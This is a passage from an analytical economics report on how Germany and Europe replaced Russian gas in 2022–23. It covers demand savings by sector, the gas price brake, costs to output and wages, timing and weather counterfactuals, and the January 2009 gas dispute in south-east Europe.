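Norway provided almost half of the extra gas, or 16 of the 33 points. LNG provided another 13, including about 7 from the United States and roughly 2 from Russia, which kept shipping LNG to Europe after its pipeline deliveries to Germany had ended. Most of the LNG arrived at terminals in Belgium, the Netherlands and France and reached Germany by pipeline. Germany opened its first LNG terminal on 17 December 2022, and its new terminals contributed only about 3 points that winter.

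Germany also kept gas that it would previously have sent on to its neighbours. In his comment on the study by Moll and colleagues, James Hamilton calls this the most important reason the disruption did less harm than people had feared. Germany's pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, or more than 40 percent, but its exports fell by most of that amount, so its net imports dropped by only about 2 billion cubic metres a month.

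The 41 percent already excludes the gas that Germany used to pass on to neighbouring countries. With that gas included, direct deliveries from Russia fell by an amount equal to 81 percent of German consumption. Hamilton's point therefore means that those countries had to deal with a large part of the total loss, but Germany's own loss was still 41 percent.

Germany's neighbours freed gas for it partly by using less themselves. Gas consumption in the EU fell by 18 percent, or 630 terawatt-hours (TWh), including in countries that had bought little from Russia. Georg Zachmann, one of Moll's co-authors, calculated that lower Dutch consumption freed gas worth 4 percent of Germany's supply. Belgium's savings added 1 percent and France's 0.5 percent. EU members had committed to reducing demand by at least 15 percent, and they kept their markets open to one another. On a Brookings podcast, Zachmann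 said this may have been the biggest surprise of the crisis, since there had been serious talk of rationing and of countries closing their borders to gas trade.

Europe imported 470 TWh more LNG than usual in those nine months. Producers could not quickly expand their export plants, so European buyers offered extremely high prices for cargoes that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Asia's LNG imports fell from 273 million tonnes to 252 million in 2022, and China accounted for 16 million tonnes of the drop. Moll and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to high prices and how much to Asia's slow recovery from the pandemic.

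Poorer countries were the least able to match European prices, though these totals don't show how much gas they gave up. At a Brookings discussion of the study, George Akerlof said that a similar shock to the world's food supply might hurt rich countries only moderately, while people in poor countries would no longer be able to afford food and their own harvests would be exported. Germany could make up the shortage by buying gas elsewhere because only one large supplier had stopped selling and Germany could outbid other customers. If every country lost the same input at once, none could replace it this way.

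### Who used less gas

The table compares consumption from July 2022 to March 2023 with the average for the same months of 2019 to 2021, as reported by Moll and colleagues. The last column shows the reductions described as possible in a second paper, which shares many authors with "What if?" and was published in early August 2022.

| Users | Usual consumption | July 2022 to March 2023 | Actual change | Change described in August 2022 |
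|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 TWh | 276 TWh | −26% | −26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 TWh | 281 TWh | −17% | −16% |
| Power stations | 87 TWh | 85 TWh | −2% | −45% |
| Total | 799 TWh | 642 TWh | −20% | −25% |

Industry was responsible for more than 60 percent of the savings. Some other statistics suggest a smaller contribution. Enerdata's *Germany’s gas consumption and imports declined in 2022*, which uses the German regulator's data, reports that industrial consumption fell by 15 percent. But that figure covers all of 2022, including the months before Russia reduced its deliveries, and the regulator counts power stations as industry.

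Power stations saved much less gas than the economists had expected. They had counted on German coal plants replacing gas plants for a large part of the savings. *The Energy Crisis in Germany* (Krebs 2023) reports that German coal plants did produce 17 percent more electricity in 2022 than in 2021, but other sources produced less. Maintenance problems at French nuclear reactors reduced their output by 82 TWh, and a drought reduced European hydropower by another 82 TWh. At the end of 2021, Germany had also closed three of its own reactors, which had generated 32 TWh a year.

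Europe therefore lacked about 180 TWh of cheap electricity, or 7 percent of its supply. A gas plant burns about two units of gas for each unit of electricity, so filling the gap with gas alone would have taken about 360 TWh of gas. The extra coal power went mostly toward filling this gap, which left little to replace gas, and EU power stations burned slightly more gas in 2022 than in 2021. The size of Germany's own saving depends somewhat on the comparison used. Krebs cites a 14 percent fall in gas-fired electricity between 2021 and 2022.

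The reduction in households' gas use is harder to explain. Wholesale gas prices rose more than tenfold, but most households had long contracts and received a bill only once a year. Retail prices roughly doubled during 2022. If that increase alone had caused the 17 percent reduction, the price elasticity would have been about −0.27, much larger than the −0.04 in the study of small German consumers described earlier. Households also began to use less gas in March 2022, before most of them were paying more.

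Besides turning down the heating, households sealed draughty doors, and some bought wood-pellet stoves. Hamilton suspects that many people felt a duty to save gas after seeing tanks enter Ukrainian villages. The government's campaign had a budget of only €40 million, about 50 cents per person, and Moll and colleagues say it aimed more at switching energy sources than at using less energy. News coverage and the fear of running out in winter may have mattered more. Zachmann and Moll both say the data cannot yet separate the effect of solidarity from that of prices.

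### How firms used less gas

BASF, the chemical company whose head had predicted disaster, is the clearest example. It makes ammonia, an ingredient of fertiliser, from natural gas. When gas became expensive, BASF cut ammonia production drastically at its main German site in Ludwigshafen. It made more at its plants elsewhere, including the United States, where gas was much cheaper, and imported the rest from other producers. In October 2022 the company told investors it had used almost 40 percent less gas in the third quarter than a year earlier.

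Little of that can have come from switching fuels. BASF used half of its gas for heat and steam and said that oil could replace 15 percent of this half, or about 7.5 percent of its total use. The rest must have come mainly from producing less in Germany and becoming more efficient.

Food producers found it easier to switch, since many use gas only to heat boilers. The Veltins brewery said it could switch its boilers from gas to fuel oil within a few hours. The sugar company Nordzucker converted more than 80 percent of its German production capacity back to oil. Another sugar company, Pfeifer & Langen, planned to burn oil at two of its factories so that a third factory could use their gas. The company had replaced lignite, a type of coal, with gas only about a year before.

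Other firms had fewer options or needed more time. The screw manufacturer Würth began converting some of its ovens from gas to electricity, a change that could take up to a year. H&R, a chemical company, said it could replace only about a quarter of its gas with coal and oil.

Moll collected these examples on Twitter in 2022 because they illustrated substitution, and some describe plans that companies had not yet carried out. They show that firms had more options than industry representatives had claimed, but not how common those options were.

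Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, searched German companies' calls with investors in the second half of 2022 for statements about gas supply and found 157 sentences about how firms were responding. Thirty percent were about other fuels, 25 percent about lower consumption, 23 percent about other gas suppliers and 8 percent about government help. These shares measure how often managers mentioned each response, which may differ from how much gas it saved.

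### Whether the shortage spread to other industries

The effects of the gas shortage mostly did not spread from chemicals and glass to the industries that depend on them, although the highest forecasts had assumed they would. From early 2022, production in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20 percent, while production in the rest of industry declined only slightly. Total industrial production fell by 0.6 percent in 2022, according to *Production in December 2022* (2023), a release from Destatis, Germany's federal statistics office.

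Moll and colleagues found the same pattern among individual branches of industry. Production tended to fall most in the branches that used the most gas relative to their sales, while many that used little gas produced as much as before or more. Imports of some energy-intensive goods rose as German production fell, and these imports presumably kept many customers supplied. In the Netherlands, industry used almost 30 percent less gas and still increased its total output.

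These figures rule out large cascading effects, as a rough calculation shows. Energy-intensive industries account for about 16 percent of German industrial production, and manufacturing for about a quarter of the economy, so a 20 percent fall in energy-intensive production directly reduces GDP by about 0.8 percent. If cascading effects had multiplied this loss by five, the top of the range in Krebs's earlier study, and had fallen only on other manufacturers, their production would have dropped by about 16 percent, but no drop close to that size occurred.

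A multiplier of two, the bottom of his range, would have reduced their production by only about 4 percent. A drop that small is harder to rule out, because a recovery from the pandemic could have hidden some of the damage from the loss of gas. Krebs points out that forecasters had expected a strong year for manufacturing in 2022, as parts shortages left over from the pandemic eased.

Moll and colleagues hoped to compare the fall in each branch's gas use with the fall in its production, but the official data on gas use by branch weren't yet available when they wrote their study. Destatis has since published figures for 2022. According to Clean Energy Wire's *High prices spurred significant drop in German industry’s energy use in 2022*, industry used more than 17 percent less gas than in 2021 and 9.1 percent less energy overall, so it shifted towards other fuels as well as using less energy.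 But totals for all of industry don't show which branches found replacements and which shut down.

Krebs reports that Germany's economic research institutes, in their 2023 joint forecast, used production and gas data for separate branches of industry to estimate how industry saved gas. They attributed two thirds of the savings to lower production and one third to other fuels and greater efficiency. Krebs concludes that there is no basis yet for saying that substitution worked.

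Both sides can be right, because they define substitution differently. When BASF stops making ammonia in Ludwigshafen, the institutes attribute the gas saved to lower production. But if German fertiliser makers use imported ammonia instead, Moll and colleagues count this as substitution by the economy as a whole. Saving gas this way fits the small effect on GDP, since the branches that cut back most employ few people and add little value for the energy they use. Still, the institutes' result shows that Germany relied more on closing gas-intensive production and importing the goods than on running its factories without gas.

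### The gas price brake

High prices encouraged people to save gas, but many households and firms could not afford them. A price cap would have made gas affordable but reduced the incentive to save it. On the advice of an expert commission set up in September 2022, the government instead chose a payment that it misleadingly called the "gas price brake". Customers still paid the full price for every unit of gas, but received a credit on their bill based on their past use.

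Moll and colleagues illustrate this with a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of gas a year at 5 cents each, for a bill of €500. If the price rises to 25 cents, the household would pay €2,500 for the same amount of gas without help.

The credit covers 80 percent of past consumption, or 8,000 kWh. For each of these kWh, the government pays the difference between the new price of 25 cents and a reference price of 12 cents. The credit is therefore 8,000 × €0.13, or €1,040, and the household's bill falls to €1,460. The credit stays the same if the household then uses less gas, so each kWh it saves still reduces its bill by 25 cents. Under a price cap of 12 cents, each kWh saved would reduce the bill by only 12 cents.

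| Gas used | Bill without help | Bill with a 12-cent cap | Bill with the price brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 kWh | €2,500 | €1,200 | €1,460 |
| 8,000 kWh | €2,000 | €960 | €960 |
| 6,000 kWh | €1,500 | €720 | €460 |

The household pays the same under both schemes if it uses 8,000 kWh. A household pays less under the price brake if it saves more than a fifth of its gas, and less under the cap if it saves less than that. The credit cannot exceed the bill, so the extra reward for saving ends once consumption falls to about 4,200 kWh.

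Some economists had proposed a cap on only the first 80 percent of past consumption. It would have produced the same bills as the price brake for households that used between 8,000 and 10,000 kWh, but below 8,000 kWh, each further kWh they cut would have saved them only 12 cents. This mattered because household consumption was often more than 20 percent below normal in individual weeks that winter.

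The price brake explains only part of the savings, since Germans had already been using less gas for months when it took effect around the end of 2022. Until then, the government had not capped gas prices, so they mostly kept their effect on consumption. The government's other measures did less to preserve the incentive to save. In the autumn, it cut the value-added tax on gas from 19 to 7 percent, which made every unit cheaper.

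### The cost in output and wages

German GDP grew by 1.9 percent in 2022. It shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of that year, fell very slightly in the next quarter and then stayed almost flat until the autumn of 2023. This was far from the collapse some had predicted. But the cost of losing Russian gas is the difference between actual GDP and what GDP would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe.

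Krebs used the research institutes' spring 2022 forecast to estimate the path GDP would otherwise have taken. The institutes had expected a strong recovery from the pandemic, and by early 2023 actual GDP was 4.3 percent below their forecast. By the same method, he puts the loss at 2.5 percent in the first year of the pandemic and 5.8 percent in the financial crisis.

The 4.3 percent appears to be the gap at the end of the first year, when it was widest. Krebs also puts the cost of the crisis at €100 billion. Elsewhere he equates €67 billion with about 2 percent of national income, so €100 billion would be about 3 percent. That is at the top of the range in "What if?", which he had criticised as too low. His method counts any error in the original forecast and every consequence of the war, including greater uncertainty and higher interest rates, as effects of the energy crisis. But the forecast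 already allowed for some of the rise in energy prices, which would make his estimate too low.

Spending on gas, which rose from 1 percent of national expenditure before the crisis to a peak of about 4 percent, provides a separate check. In the simple formula, this rise and a 20 percent cut imply an elasticity of about 0.14 and a loss of about 0.5 percent of output. Germany's long-term import contracts may have kept its spending below what the gas was worth to users, so the true elasticity could be lower. The estimate also leaves out weaker demand. Still, it supports an elasticity close to 0.1 and well above zero.

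Neither side's worst case happened, so it is hard to tell which side was right. For the high forecasts, Krebs assumed that industry would lose 53 percent of its gas, but it gave up only 26 percent. "What if?" assumed a national shortfall of 30 percent, but consumption fell by 20 percent. The outcome is good evidence that a cut of a fifth was manageable, but much weaker evidence about a cut of a half.

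GDP also leaves out the harm from more expensive imports. Germany used 5.4 percent less energy in 2022 but paid €137 billion for its net energy imports, up from €70 billion in 2021.

Workers bore much of this cost. Consumer prices rose by 6.9 percent in 2022 and wages by much less, so real wages fell by 4 percent, the largest decline since records began in 1950. Gas was only part of the reason, since food and other forms of energy had also become more expensive. By Krebs's method, real wages ended the first year 3.4 percent below forecast, compared with 0.8 percent in the pandemic and 0.4 percent in the financial crisis. Unemployment barely changed. Real wages began to recover in early 2023, partly because the government subsidised one-off payments from employers.

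Taxpayers paid as well. In the example above, the government covers €1,040 of one household's bill. It also gave up tax revenue on gas and spent heavily on filling Germany's storage sites. Krebs writes that until late August 2022 the government was buying gas on world markets at any price, which helped drive prices up. Public spending to support households and firms probably kept GDP from falling further, so some of the cost appears in the public finances instead of in lost output.

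### German industry since 2023

Energy-intensive industry has not recovered. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall* reports Destatis figures showing that production in these industries fell by 15.2 percent between the invasion in February 2022 and March 2026, compared with 9.5 percent in industry as a whole. The energy-intensive industries regained a little of what they lost in 2022 and then stopped improving. In July 2026 their production was 0.5 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Production in July 2026* (2026).

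Particle.news' *Germany's Energy-Intensive Industry Output Down 15% Since 2022, Destatis Says* lists production declines of 25 percent for glass and ceramics, 18.5 percent for paper and 18.1 percent for chemicals. Oil refining, however, grew by 24.6 percent, as Chemical Processing's *German Energy-Intensive Sectors Face Job Losses Amid Rising Costs* (2026) reports. Energy-intensive industries employed about 53,200 fewer people (6.3 percent) in March 2026 than in February 2022. Since their production fell by more than twice that percentage, firms seem to have kept many workers they needed less.

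Industry's gas use also stayed low after the emergency passed. *Der Erdgasabsatz an die Industrie sank 2023 um 8,5 Prozent*, a chart from the energy think tank Agora Energiewende, shows gas sales to industry falling from 370 TWh in 2021 to 304 TWh in 2022 and 278 TWh in 2023. The second fall came as gas became much cheaper than at its peak. Firms that had only been waiting for lower prices should have started using more.

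It is unclear how much of the lasting damage comes from losing Russian gas. Destatis blames high energy prices in general, including electricity prices. Krebs left long-run effects out of his study, and no other study seems to isolate the part due to gas.

The official figures allow only a rough comparison. If energy-intensive industries still make up about 16 percent of industrial production, the rest of industry must have shrunk by about 8 percent since February 2022. If weak demand and other general problems would have reduced energy-intensive production by the same amount, then about 7 points of its 15 percent decline would be due to its heavy use of energy, and gas would account for some of those 7 points. Energy could account for more of the decline if its high price also harmed the rest of industry.

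The decline elsewhere in industry also complicates the evidence on cascading effects. Some damage from the gas crisis may have reached other manufacturers slowly, for example through more expensive materials. But people in 2022 feared that missing parts and chemicals would stop other factories within months, and the later decline is not evidence that this happened.

A loss can be small in the first year and still persist. If the end of cheap gas makes an economy 1 percent smaller, growth is one point lower in the first year and can then return to normal. But the economy remains 1 percent smaller than it would have been, and over ten years the loss adds up to about a tenth of one year's output. Growth figures after the first year would not show this continuing loss.

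With more time, firms can also adapt in more ways, some of which harm the places where they operate. In the first winter, BASF could import ammonia and leave its German plants idle. Its customers kept producing, and the plants could have restarted if cheap gas had returned. But in the autumn of 2023, gas still cost two or three times as much as before the crisis. A company that expects such prices to last has little reason to restart an idle plant or replace it when it wears out, and will prefer to build the next one where gas is cheaper. The imports that kept the first-year loss small and the loss of German production and jobs then become permanent.

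## How much time Germany had to adapt

Germany lost its last direct pipeline deliveries of Russian gas on 31 August 2022, three months before the coldest part of the year. By then Russia had been holding back gas for more than a year, and prices had been rising for almost as long. The 2022 cutoff therefore tests how an economy copes when it has months of warning and a summer to fill its gas storage.

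### A cutoff in stages

Moll and colleagues date the start of the gas crisis to the summer of 2021. Russia withheld almost 20 percent of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe, and the price of gas rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour at the beginning of the year to almost €150 in December. The media paid little attention, but Bruegel (2021), a think tank in Brussels, warned on 21 December that Europe might not have enough gas in storage for the winter.

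| Date | Event | Months left until December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Russia begins to withhold gas | About 17 |
| 24 February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine | 9 |
| Spring 2022 | Russia stops supplying Poland and Bulgaria and closes the Yamal pipeline route to Germany | About 7 |
| June 2022 | Russia cuts Nord Stream 1 to 40 percent of capacity | About 5½ |
| July 2022 | Russia cuts it to about 20 percent | 4 |
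| 31 August 2022 | Russia stops it completely | 3 |

The time left until December matters because Germans use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer, mainly for heating. Germany's storage sites hold 246 terawatt-hours (TWh) when full, enough for about two winter months or six summer months. Much of the gas that arrives in summer goes into storage, so a cutoff then mainly slows the refilling, while a cutoff in winter drains storage faster than usual. Germany had 66 TWh in storage on 1 April 2022 and had filled its storage completely by early November.

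Industry had started to adapt months before the war. *Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis* (Ruhnau, Stiewe and colleagues, 2023) compares each month's gas use from September 2021 with what earlier years would predict, after allowing for temperature, season and long-term trends. Industry used 4 percent less than predicted in September 2021 and 27 percent less in October 2022. Much of the early saving came from ammonia producers, who cut output when gas prices first jumped. They raised it again in November 2021, once ammonia prices had caught up, and the savings of early 2022 came from other industries.

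This growth fits the Le Chatelier principle, but time explains only part of it, because gas also became far more expensive over those thirteen months. Ruhnau and colleagues suggest that some firms responded late because they had long-term contracts to deliver their own products. German industry had been cutting its gas use for almost a year when Nord Stream 1 stopped.

### Fast and slow adjustments

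The table sorts the main adjustments by the approximate time they take. The last column gives their size from July 2022 to March 2023 as a share of Germany's usual gas consumption, calculated from Moll and colleagues' figures.

| Adjustment | Time needed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Households and small businesses heat less | Days to weeks | 7% |
| LNG cargoes go to existing European terminals | Weeks | 10% |
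| More Norwegian gas reaches Germany | Weeks to months | 16% |
| Power stations burn coal instead of gas | Weeks to months | Under 1% |
| Industry changes fuels, produces less or becomes more efficient | Hours to a year or more | 12% |
| New LNG terminals open in Germany | About seven months | 3% |
| Owners install heat pumps, insulate buildings or build plants elsewhere | Years | Small, with no separate estimate |

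Storage is missing from the table because Germany added more gas to it over these nine months than in earlier years. Storage fell from 246 TWh in early November to about 160 TWh at the end of March, leaving most of the buffer unused. The 86 TWh released was less than Germany burned in December alone.

Germany got through the winter mostly by using pipelines, terminals and boilers that already existed. It built its new terminals unusually fast by German standards. Randall Kroszner, an economist who discussed the study by Moll and colleagues, noted that the government approved them in May and that they were working in December, although such projects normally need many layers of approval. By December, however, the heating season was well under way.

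Bruegel's *Can Europe survive painlessly without Russian gas?* (2022) reports that the EU imported 80 TWh of LNG in the first 24 days of January 2022, a third more than in the same days of December. Even after that increase, the whole EU was receiving only about 23 TWh a week. Although a single ship can change course in a day, replacing a large part of a year's gas supply takes months of deliveries.

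Households also responded quickly. In March 2022, the first full month of the war, small consumers used 10 percent less gas than Ruhnau and colleagues' model predicted. In January, Bruegel had expected that turning thermostats down slightly and taking similar small measures would save about 2 percent of the gas used for heating.

Clean Energy Wire's *Solidarity topped high prices as main driver of heating savings* describes a later analysis by DIW, a German economic research institute, of more than 100,000 apartment buildings. The analysis linked about four times as much of the 2022 saving to political motives, such as solidarity during the war, as to higher prices. People might not respond as quickly to a shortage that no enemy caused.

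The percentages make the savings in mild months look larger than they were. Small consumers saved 28 percent in September 2022, their highest percentage, but this came to 4.8 TWh, slightly less than the 4.9 TWh they saved in March. A household that lowers its room temperature by one degree saves a larger share of its gas in autumn than in January, when it needs far more.

Power stations contributed little, even though, according to OSW's *Germany* (2023), Germany brought 7 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity back into service. The shortfalls in French nuclear power and European hydropower described in the previous section explain much of this. Ruhnau and colleagues add that gas plants were already the most expensive to run by May 2021. Operators who could burn coal instead had a reason to do so from then on, so further increases in the gas price made little difference.

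Some firms could switch fuels within hours, but often only because they had prepared. The glassmaker Schott could run its melting furnaces on propane and had bought large stocks in advance. The paper manufacturer Schoellershammer planned to replace half its gas by converting a boiler to oil, which would take until early January. The chipmaker Infineon aimed to save two thirds of its gas by the end of 2022, mainly by changing the fuel for its air conditioning. Moll and colleagues list all three as examples of substitution. In a cutoff without warning, Schott would have had to find propane at the same time as everyone else, and Schoellershammer would have spent months with a boiler that still needed gas.

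### What if the gas had stopped in April?

Many Germans who opposed an embargo in spring 2022 later argued that Germany had got through the winter only because it kept buying Russian gas until August. Moll and colleagues tested this by asking how much gas would have been left if deliveries had stopped on 1 April.

Germany ended the winter with about 160 TWh of gas in storage, or 65 percent of capacity. From April to August it had imported about 100 TWh of Russian gas, equal to 40 percent of storage capacity. Without that gas, and with everything else unchanged, it would have entered the winter with storage about 60 percent full instead of completely full, and ended it with about 60 TWh, or 25 percent. The lowest level on record is 35 TWh, in March 2018. Storage would not have run out earlier in the year either, because demand is low in summer.

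Two thirds of the 100 TWh arrived in April and May, before Russia cut Nord Stream 1, so the dispute is mostly about two months of deliveries. The 100 TWh includes only the Russian gas that stayed in Germany. In April, for example, Germany received about 50 TWh directly from Russia and passed about 15 TWh on to its neighbours, who would have lost it if supplies had stopped.

The calculation assumes that Germans would have used as much gas as they did. They saved 157 TWh between July and March, and if they had saved 60 TWh less, storage would have been empty by spring. Moll and colleagues expect that Germans would have saved more, because prices would have been higher and storage would have been visibly low. Saving another 2 percent of annual consumption would have left storage a third full. Firms would also have had a reason to start converting equipment in April instead of the summer.

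This is plausible, since German users did cut back further as the crisis grew. But some of the extra savings would have come from factories producing less, and Moll and colleagues accept that higher or earlier price rises would probably have increased the economic cost. They calculated whether the gas would have lasted, but not how much more output Germany would have lost by making it last.

The assumption that other imports would have stayed the same is harder to judge. The scenario cuts off the whole EU, so every member state would have been looking for replacement gas from April, and Germany's neighbours would have had less to pass on. But European storage was so full in October and November 2022 that LNG tankers queued off the coast, unable to unload, and emptier storage would have had room for their gas.

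Moll and colleagues repeated the exercise for the EU and found that it, too, ended the winter with more gas than it had bought from Russia since March. They add that Hungary and Slovakia might have faced much greater difficulties. An EU total can hide such problems because gas cannot always reach the countries that need it. According to Bruegel, Spain and Portugal could import 40 TWh a month and use only 30, but their pipelines to the rest of Europe carried at most 5. Fraunhofer SCAI's *Stop of Russian gas supplies* (2022) also reports weaknesses in the infrastructure, based on a simulation of the entire European pipeline network.

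Germany's leading economic research institutes, however, concluded that an immediate stop to Russian gas deliveries in April 2022 would have left the country short of gas (Joint Economic Forecast, *On the Threat of a Gas Gap in Germany*, June 2022). By June the expected shortfall had disappeared because storage was much fuller, although manufacturers still faced some risk in the coming winter.

The institutes had to forecast monthly supplies before the winter, and ran many simulations because they could not know how the winter would turn out. Moll and colleagues could use the actual weather, imports and savings. Their result is good evidence that Germany would have got through that particular winter, but a government deciding in April also had to consider worse ones.

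Even a cutoff on 1 April would have left eight months until December. Germany would have lost a source of gas for filling its storage, but households and firms would have had just as much time to prepare and more reason to do so. The counterfactual therefore extends the evidence to a larger loss of gas, but not to a shorter warning.

### Weather and other luck

Germany's winter of 2022–23 averaged 2.9°C, slightly colder than the 3.0°C average of the previous four winters, although many people credited a mild winter with saving the country. For a closer comparison, Moll and colleagues use heating degree days, which add up how far each day's temperature falls below 18°C. Germany had 2,736 in 2022, compared with about 2,850 predicted by the long-term trend, which declines as the climate warms.

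Germany used 854 TWh of gas in 2022, 142 TWh less than the 996 TWh expected in a year of normal temperature. Milder weather, a difference of 114 degree days, accounts for about 18 TWh of that saving, or less than 13 percent.

The share of the saving due to weather depends on which baseline counts as normal. Using the same relationship between cold and gas use, it is about 20 percent if the baseline is the previous decade's average of 2,933 degree days, and about a third if it is 2021, the coldest year since 2013. The trend is the best of the three baselines, because a forecaster in early 2022 should have expected a warmer year than the average of the past ten. Under all three, most of the saving had causes other than the weather.

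The calculation also covers calendar year 2022, which includes two months before the invasion and leaves out the first three months of 2023. In the monthly figures for April 2022 to March 2023, mild weather made much difference only in October, when storage was nearly full and had little room for the gas saved. December was unusually cold. Germans would normally have used 123 TWh of gas in a month with 500 degree days, as December had, but they used 107 TWh.

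A separate estimate by Ruhnau and colleagues supports this. They model heating more carefully, since gas use does not double when degree days double, and they still find that Germany used 23 percent less gas in the second half of 2022 than the weather would predict. That is slightly more than the 20 percent Moll and colleagues found for July to March without adjusting for temperature.

Cold weather would have mattered more after an April cutoff than after the actual one. According to Moll and colleagues, a year as cold as 2021 would have raised German gas use by about 61 TWh. Germany could have covered this from the 160 TWh it actually had left. After an April cutoff, it would have had only 60 TWh left, and the extra demand would have used up all of it unless Germany had saved or imported more gas.

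Europe had both bad and good luck in the world's gas markets. In June 2022 a fire shut down Freeport LNG in Texas, the world's fourth-largest plant for liquefying gas, and the plant did not load another cargo until mid-February 2023. It could have produced more than 100 TWh in that time, as much as all the Russian gas Germany used or stored from April to August. Some of it would have gone to Europe. But Asia cut its LNG purchases by roughly twice the amount Freeport failed to produce, which left more for Europe.

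Moll and colleagues conclude that Europe had more bad luck than good. But if about half of the drop in Asian gas demand was due to the slow recovery from the pandemic rather than high prices, that good luck alone was roughly as large as the supply lost in the Freeport outage.

The timing of Russia's cuts probably helped Germany. Russia reduced deliveries in steps and made most of the cuts in summer, when Germans needed the least gas.

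### A cutoff in midwinter

Four weeks before the invasion, Bruegel modelled a harder case, in which Russian gas deliveries stopped at the beginning of February. On 24 January 2022, EU gas storage was 42 percent full, compared with 56 percent at the same time in earlier years, and Russia was still sending about 18 TWh a week. Bruegel expected storage to fall to about 320 TWh in April if these deliveries continued, and to 140 TWh if they stopped. If they stopped and the weather was extremely cold, storage would be empty by the end of March.

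The 180 TWh difference equals ten weeks of Russian deliveries. A cutoff at the same weekly rate starting on 1 December 2021 would have lasted about seventeen weeks by the end of March and removed about 310 TWh. Without further savings or imports, the EU would have used up almost all its remaining gas, even in ordinary weather.

Bruegel's list of emergency measures includes little that could have helped within a few days. Gas already in pipelines and in the tanks at LNG terminals might have delayed shortages by a few days at most. Some power stations could have burned oil instead. Industry could only have responded quickly by producing less, and governments might have had to order less essential factories to close. Pipelines and terminals had room for another 17 TWh a week, nearly enough to replace the Russian gas, but Norway was already delivering all it could and there was little spare LNG.

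Bruegel still thought the EU as a whole would probably get through to the summer, though some countries might need emergency measures. The forecast relied mainly on gas already in storage and on spring being two months away. Even if it proved correct, it would be weak evidence of how well Europeans could replace gas, because most would not yet have had to.

Storage has the same effect in a study that appears to cover a much shorter period. *Economic impacts of a drastic gas supply shock and short-term mitigation strategies* (Pichler, Hurt and colleagues, 2024) estimated Austria's losses in the first two months after a complete stop of Russian gas on 1 June 2022. Russia supplied 80 percent of the gas Austria used. The table shows how other measures would reduce the loss, as a share of annual consumption, depending on whether EU countries shared their gas.

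| | EU countries share gas | Each country buys its own |
|---|---|---|
| Russian gas lost | −80% | −80% |
| Additional imports | +56% | +28% |
| Gas from storage | +7% | +15% |
| Fuel switching in power and heat plants | +10% | +10% |
| Less heating and other savings | +2% | +3% |
| Remaining shortfall | −5% | −24% |
| Shortfall for industry | −10% | −53% |
| Loss of output over two months | 1.7% | 8.4% |

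Cooperation would have helped Austria more than all of its own savings and fuel switching combined. This was not really tested, because Austria kept buying Russian gas, which still made up most of its gas purchases in early 2024.

The two-month loss estimates also count on adjustments made later in the year. Pichler and colleagues add up the imports and savings expected over a whole year, then apply the average shortfall from the start. Austria could spread the loss this way because its storage held almost six months' worth of the missing Russian deliveries on 1 June. A country that lost something it could not store would face most of the loss at once, before new supplies arrived or anyone changed fuels.

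Germany's winter is strong evidence that a rich economy with months of warning, full storage and other suppliers can manage with a fifth less gas. It offers almost no evidence about the first days of a shortage, because gas never ran short. Households' gas savings in March 2022 show that people can cut back within weeks, but gas was still flowing at the time.

Pichler and colleagues mention a case from Turkey that comes closer, because factories had to cut their gas use almost immediately. When imports fell sharply, gas-intensive industrial plants had to use 40 percent less gas for ten days. Afterwards, production growth was 5.6 percent lower in the industries that relied most on gas than in those that relied on it less. This difference doesn't measure how much the less dependent industries also lost.

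## Cutoffs that lasted weeks: gas in 2009 and Japanese parts in 2011

In January 2009, Bulgaria, Slovakia and Serbia lost almost all their imported gas within about two days, in freezing weather, and got it back two weeks later. In March 2011, an earthquake in Japan interrupted deliveries of parts to factories there and abroad. Neither shock lasted long enough for most users to change their equipment, so both are closer to the immediate horizon than anything Germany went through in 2022.

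### The gas dispute of January 2009

By the end of 2008, Russia's Gazprom and Ukraine's Naftogaz had not agreed on a price for Ukraine's gas or a fee for carrying Russian gas across Ukraine to Europe. Gazprom stopped supplying Ukraine on 1 January 2009. Deliveries to 16 EU countries and Moldova fell drastically on 6 January and stopped completely the next day, according to *The Russo-Ukrainian gas dispute of January 2009* (Pirani, Stern and Yafimava, 2009), a study for the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. Deliveries resumed on 20 January.

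The European Commission's *The January 2009 Gas Supply Disruption to the EU* (2009) puts the loss at 20 percent of the EU's gas supply. The EU was missing about 300 million cubic metres a day, and its storage sites had spare capacity to release about 800 million, but the pipelines could not carry that gas to the countries that had lost the most.

Governments had some warning. Gazprom announced on 18 December that it might cut off Ukraine, and a Russian deputy prime minister told all EU members in writing that an interruption might be inevitable. Russia gave no further notice before it stopped all gas crossing Ukraine. Industry representatives had thought a disruption on this scale "impossible", and the Commission found that there was no contingency plan for it.

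On 9 January, the EU's Gas Coordination Group, which brings together governments and the gas industry, listed cuts of 100 percent for Bulgaria and Serbia and 97 percent for Slovakia. The list does not define these percentages, but they probably refer to imports, since Serbia still produced 8 percent of the gas it needed. *Cost Curves for Gas Supply Security* (Silve and Noël, 2010) puts Russia's share of each country's gas consumption at between 92 and 99 percent. All three countries therefore lost more than nine tenths of their usual supply, compared with 41 percent for Germany in 2022.

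| | Bulgaria | Slovakia | Serbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian share of gas consumption | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| Cut listed on 9 January | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Gas in storage | Covered 35% of demand | Covered 76% or 97% of demand | Less than one day's use |
| What stopped | District heating for days, most gas-using industry | Large industrial users | Heating in some cities, some industry |
| Main replacements | Storage and fuel oil | Storage, then gas from the Czech Republic | Fuel oil and gas from Hungary |

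### Heating and industry

Hardly any Bulgarian households burned gas themselves. About a third of the country's gas went to plants that produce heat, much of it for district heating, which pipes hot water into apartment buildings. Industry used half. Storage and domestic production could meet between a quarter and a third of peak winter demand, but Bulgaria already used both at close to the maximum rate in cold months. It could therefore add little supply when imports stopped, and gas use fell from about 13 million cubic metres a day to about 6 million.

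The heating plants should have been able to switch to oil, since the rules required them to keep two weeks' worth of heavy fuel oil on site. Sofia's district heating company took almost a week to switch. Schülke's *The Gas Crisis and South-East Europe* cites a talk by Olivier Silla, a Commission official, who said that Bulgarian plants generally needed about two days and that there was no district heating in the meantime.

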